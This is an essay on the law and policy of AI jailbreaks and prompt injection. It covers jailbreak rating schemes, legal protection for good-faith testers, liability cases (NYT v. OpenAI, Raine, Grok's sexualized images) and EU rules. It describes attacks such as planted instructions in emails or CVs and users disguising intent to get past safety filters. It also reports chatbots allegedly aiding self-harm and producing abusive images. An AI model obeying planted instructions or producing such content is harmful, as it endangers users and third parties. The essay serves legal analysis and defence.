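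The idea of a CVSS for jailbreaks predates the Fable 5 affair. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bounty program 0DIN, describes a numerical scheme also modeled on CVSS. Support from the largest developers is newer. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November 2026, which grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's, so at least the outline seems to be gaining support beyond Anthropic.

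### Protection for people who test models

A researcher who wants to report a jailbreak first has to produce one. Doing so usually breaks the developer's terms of use and, in Kilovaty's view, might be a federal crime. Conventional security researchers faced the same problem for decades and have won some protection.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". They must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use what they learn mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify. The policy doesn't bind courts or stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting.

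The policy's wording suits some AI research much better than others. A researcher who reproduces an attack like EchoLeak is clearly investigating a security flaw, but one who checks whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women is not, even if the work is useful. Jailbreaks fall in between, because it depends on what a refusal is. Getting past a refusal in good faith is security research if the refusal is a security boundary, but the policy may not cover the researcher if the refusal is only a rule about content.

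The same difficulty came up in copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical protections on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and an existing one covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for another exemption to let them test generative AI for bias and harmful output as well as for security flaws. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the request.

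The Librarian refused in October 2024, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register accepted that the research was important, but she concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as their power to close accounts, which an exemption from copyright law wouldn't change. The refusal was only a partial defeat for researchers, because it suggests that typing an unusual prompt often doesn't count as getting around a technical protection under copyright law. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

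Researchers have therefore also asked AI companies for protection. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer legal and technical safe harbours to people who test their models in good faith and follow their disclosure rules. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue these people, and the technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing. The technical one probably matters more from day to day, since a developer can close an account in seconds without going to court. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt.

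A safe harbour protects only the conduct it describes. Many companies tie theirs to their vulnerability programs, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that because those programs often exclude jailbreaks, the protection may not clearly cover them. A tester who looks for harmful answers could then break the usage policy and get no protection for reporting them.

Calling jailbreaks hacking makes it easier to accuse a tester of a computer crime, but it also gives the tester the best claim to be a security researcher. Calling them social engineering weakens both the accusation and the defence. People who test companies by deceiving staff, as Hadnagy does, rely on the client's consent, and the 2022 policy was not written for them. Bounty rules also commonly forbid researchers from phishing or otherwise deceiving a company's employees. If a company describes prompt injection as social engineering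 and its rules forbid social engineering, a cautious researcher may reasonably wonder whether sending the company's agent a false story is allowed.

OpenAI avoids that result in practice by paying for some prompt injections even though it calls them social engineering. Other developers could avoid it by describing the testing they permit. They could say, for example, that researchers may use their own accounts to give a model false stories, strings or reworded requests, as long as no real person's data or money is at risk. This would also protect the people whose work is hardest to classify. Amazon's researchers had the support of a large company when they typed "fix this code", but a student who typed the same words to test the safeguards would need to know in advance whether they could lose their account.

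## Who answers for the harm

When someone manipulates a model and a person gets hurt, the manipulator may be anonymous or unable to pay, and is sometimes the person who got hurt. Claimants therefore tend to sue the developer or the company that deployed the model.

Word choice can influence a dispute over who is responsible for the harm before anyone examines the facts. A company that says an outsider "hacked" its model sounds like a victim. Saying that someone "tricked" the model makes the product seem easy to fool, and saying that people only used the model in ways it allows makes the design seem at fault.

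Calling the manipulation hacking helps a company less than it seems to, because an exploit needs a flaw in the company's system. If burglars open a bank's vault with a hairpin, the bank is a victim, but it also has to explain why the lock was so weak.

### OpenAI and The New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Its evidence included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. In February 2024, OpenAI (2024) asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and wrote that "the Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to OpenAI, this person needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, fed the model portions of the articles and used "deceptive prompts" that broke the terms of use.

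OpenAI used the word "hacked" to support its claim that "normal people" don't use its products the way the newspaper did, so ChatGPT is no substitute for a subscription. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. None of OpenAI's four legal grounds was about hacking. It argued that some of the copying had happened too long ago to sue over, that it hadn't known of specific infringements by users, and that two other claims failed under copyright law.

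The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024) calls the allegation that the newspaper hacked OpenAI's products "as irrelevant as it is false". The newspaper said it had given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its articles, and had needed to test the model because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data.

Both sides say the prompts contained text from the articles, so their accounts of the method are closer than the rhetoric suggests. Giving a model the start of an article and letting it continue involves no obvious lie. It resembles the case of honest rewording, where people disagree about whether the user did something wrong. OpenAI's stronger point is the number of attempts, which is evidence of how often ordinary readers would get such results. But OpenAI also promised to fix the bug, so by its own account both an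 outside wrongdoer and a defective product were involved.

The court has not needed to decide whether the newspaper hacked anything. In April 2025 it let the claims about users' infringement proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). The case is now part of a large group of copyright suits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How OpenAI may face a day of reckoning in the tort lawsuit* (2026) gives 16 October 2026 as the deadline for the last briefs on whether to decide those suits without a trial.

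### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

OpenAI answered in November that Raine had deliberately worked around the safety filters by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* quotes a list of possible causes that includes "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI also relied on its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

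In its defence, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company added that the original complaint had quoted his chats selectively.

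The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family's *First Amended Complaint* calls Raine's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". It alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI stopped telling ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and instructed it to stay in the conversation instead. It also alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

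The same instructions told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm and to provide crisis resources, so "programmed to act" is not quite right either. If the parents' account of the conversations is accurate, the model broke some of OpenAI's rules while following others. That could still be a design defect, but it would involve failed safeguards as well as badly chosen instructions.

The parents' best evidence on the safeguards is a post OpenAI published the day they sued, in which it admitted that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A weakness that appears during ordinary long use is hard to describe as circumvention. But the post doesn't establish what OpenAI knew in April. The parents argue that the company mostly tested its model with single prompts, which might mean it hadn't yet found the problem. That would help OpenAI argue that it didn't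 know about the weakness, but make it harder to argue that it had tested carefully enough.

ChatGPT's referrals to help also support both sides, because they show both that it gave warnings and that it repeatedly registered signs of danger. If Raine did disguise his intentions, he used something like a pretext, but a safeguard for people in crisis has to allow for those who hide how they feel.

In his written answers to the Senate, *Questions for the Record* (2025), Adam's father, Matthew Raine, objected to shifting responsibility to parents. The Decoder had similarly objected to shifting responsibility for prompt injection to users.

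No trial has yet tested the defence. The Superior Court of California (2026) grouped the Raine case with similar suits in February 2026. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits in July, and that lawyers told the judge the number could soon reach 50 or more. In August the judge chose lead lawyers for the claimants, the latest step reported in MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

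### Musk on Grok

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Elon Musk's side gave different explanations within about two weeks. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's own account admitting "lapses in safeguards". X's safety team instead blamed the users who had written the prompts and threatened to suspend them, as Ars Technica reported in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

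Musk gave the third explanation in a post on X on 14 January 2026. He wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He conceded that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes have an unexpected result, and said the company would fix the bug immediately if that happened.

The available evidence suggests that hacking doesn't explain most of the images. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 50,000 requests to Grok from the last week of December and the first day of January. The requests were plainly worded, and KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that common words included "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini". OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written summary, puts the total at about 3 million sexualized images between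 29 December and 9 January, some 23,000 of them likely depicting minors. That would be more than 170 images a minute, too many to attribute to a few skilled attackers.

Musk's narrower claim is harder to check. He spoke of naked minors, whereas the count covers sexualized images, and common words in 50,000 requests can't show how users obtained the worst pictures. Some of those pictures may have involved a real jailbreak. But that week X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, which suggests that the main problem was that the product had allowed these edits.

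Musk made his remark on social media rather than as a legal defence, so nobody had to rule on it. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations that January.

### Foreseeability, causation and terms of use

A court will usually ask whether the manipulation was foreseeable. In American product liability law, a maker can be liable for harm from misuse it could reasonably expect, such as someone standing on a chair, as well as from intended use. Developers pay for reports of jailbreaks and train classifiers to block them, so they can hardly claim that jailbreaks in general are unforeseeable.

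AI companies can argue that they couldn't foresee a particular harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned. The same question could arise in a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. A federal judge allowed that suit to go ahead in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Much will depend on how broadly a court describes the risk, because a company can easily foresee that some users in crisis will get past its safeguards, but usually can't foresee that a particular user will attack a particular person.

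A developer may also argue that someone else's wrongdoing broke the chain of causation between its own carelessness and the harm. Saying the model was "hacked" implies this. But under a widely followed American rule, a wrongdoer's act doesn't break the chain if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves a broken lock on the front door can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. By the same reasoning, a company that gave its email assistant no protection against planted instructions couldn't simply blame whoever planted them. The injured person would still have to prove that the company was careless.

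American courts traditionally treated suicide as breaking the chain of causation, with exceptions that vary between states. This makes OpenAI's causation argument in Raine stronger than it would be if an outsider had planted the text.

Terms of use matter least when the injured person never accepted them. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the claim that ChatGPT encouraged Stein-Erik Solberg to kill his mother. She can't have waived her rights through someone else's use of a chatbot, and neither can the women whose photographs other people gave to Grok. Raine did use ChatGPT, but California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and his parents are also suing for their own loss.

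Breaking the terms can still be evidence that the user misused the product or was partly at fault. It is weaker evidence when the forbidden use is what the safeguards exist to prevent. A business that buys an agent, by contrast, may have agreed to limit what the supplier has to pay.

### A duty for those who deploy agents

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their loss. Khanna wants the law to impose such a duty on companies that deploy AI agents, so that they must take reasonable steps to protect against indirect prompt injection. He proposes closer oversight for agents that can change files or run commands, especially in high-risk industries.

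His precedent is the clothing company Guess's 2003 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, over a website that was open to SQL injection. A visitor had used the attack to read customers' credit card numbers. The weakness was well known and the company could have fixed it cheaply.

The precedent is narrower than Khanna implies. The FTC charged Guess with deceiving customers by telling them it protected their data, and announced the case as its third over false claims about information security. The case ended in a settlement rather than a court ruling, and the settlement didn't establish that careless companies owe their customers damages. The case would be a closer precedent for a company that advertised its agent as safe from prompt injection.

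Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, but prompt injection has no equivalent fix. A court can therefore ask whether a shop used parameterised queries, but it can't fault a company for lacking a comparable defence against prompt injection.

Negligence law doesn't require a cure, however. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it would be expected to prevent. In symbols, leaving out a precaution is careless if

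$$B < (p_0 - p_1)L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p₀* and *p₁* are the chances of the loss without and with it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose an accounting firm's agent pays bills with its clients' money, and each year there is a 2% chance that a planted instruction will make it send $900,000 to a criminal. The expected loss is $18,000 a year. Requiring a phone call before the agent uses any new bank account costs $5,000 and cuts the chance to 0.2%, which saves $16,200. A better classifier costs $10,000 and cuts the chance to 1.5%, which saves $4,500. On these invented figures, the firm would be careless to skip the call, but it could reasonably skip the classifier.

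The analogy with SQL injection therefore works for limits on what an agent can do, but much less well for the model's own resistance to manipulation. Courts could also judge companies against such limits, because OpenAI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OWASP all recommend them. The lack of a fix can even count against a company. A firm that gives an agent unrestricted access to clients' accounts, knowing that it will sometimes follow strangers' instructions, has less excuse than Guess, which could at least have believed its website was secure.

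American courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, so a new statute imposing Khanna's duty might have to cover stolen money and leaked credentials. It would also have to divide responsibility between the company that deploys an agent and the developer of the model, since only the developer can retrain it.

### The European rules

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. They must resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to change their behaviour by "exploiting system vulnerabilities". Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

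These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of those models must carry out adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and protect the models from attack.

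Khanna would classify agents by risk "in line with" the Act, but the Act's high-risk list is based mostly on a system's purpose, not its powers. Software that screens job applicants is on the list, so its maker will have to guard against instructions hidden in CVs. An agent that only pays a company's invoices generally isn't, although it may have access to far more money. The wording of Article 15 also fits attacks by outsiders better than jailbreaks by a system's own users, who may not be "unauthorized third parties".

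The AI Act doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation, but the new Product Liability Directive lets them claim it for harm caused by defective products. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The previous rules still apply to older products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use and any relevant cybersecurity requirements.

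Under the directive, a manufacturer would find it hard to avoid liability by blaming a hacker. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same. The preamble gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer can try to recover the money from the attacker, but bears the risk of not finding them. Courts may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so a defence like OpenAI's in Raine would still matter. The manufacturer can't use its terms of use to exclude liability.

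A claimant must still show that being open to manipulation is a defect. Manufacturers will argue that nobody is entitled to expect a model that can't be fooled, since none exists. They also have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time made the defect impossible to discover, though member states may restrict it. That defence looks weak for prompt injection, even if nobody could have fixed the problem, because people have discussed it publicly since 2022. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can also lead a court to presume a defect, but claimants can't rely on Article 15 for this until its duties apply.

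The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose agent pays a forged invoice gets nothing. The directive also doesn't cover the damage from an email like the one in EchoLeak, which leaks a company's files without destroying them. According to the preamble, information is not a product, so a developer could argue that a dangerous answer is only information. A claimant would reply that the defective product is the software that produced the answer.

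In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on fault-based claims over AI, so negligence remains a matter for national law. Outside the EU, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce began consulting in January 2026 on a legal statement about what people harmed by AI can claim under English law, and from whom (Young, 2026, *When chatbots mislead*).
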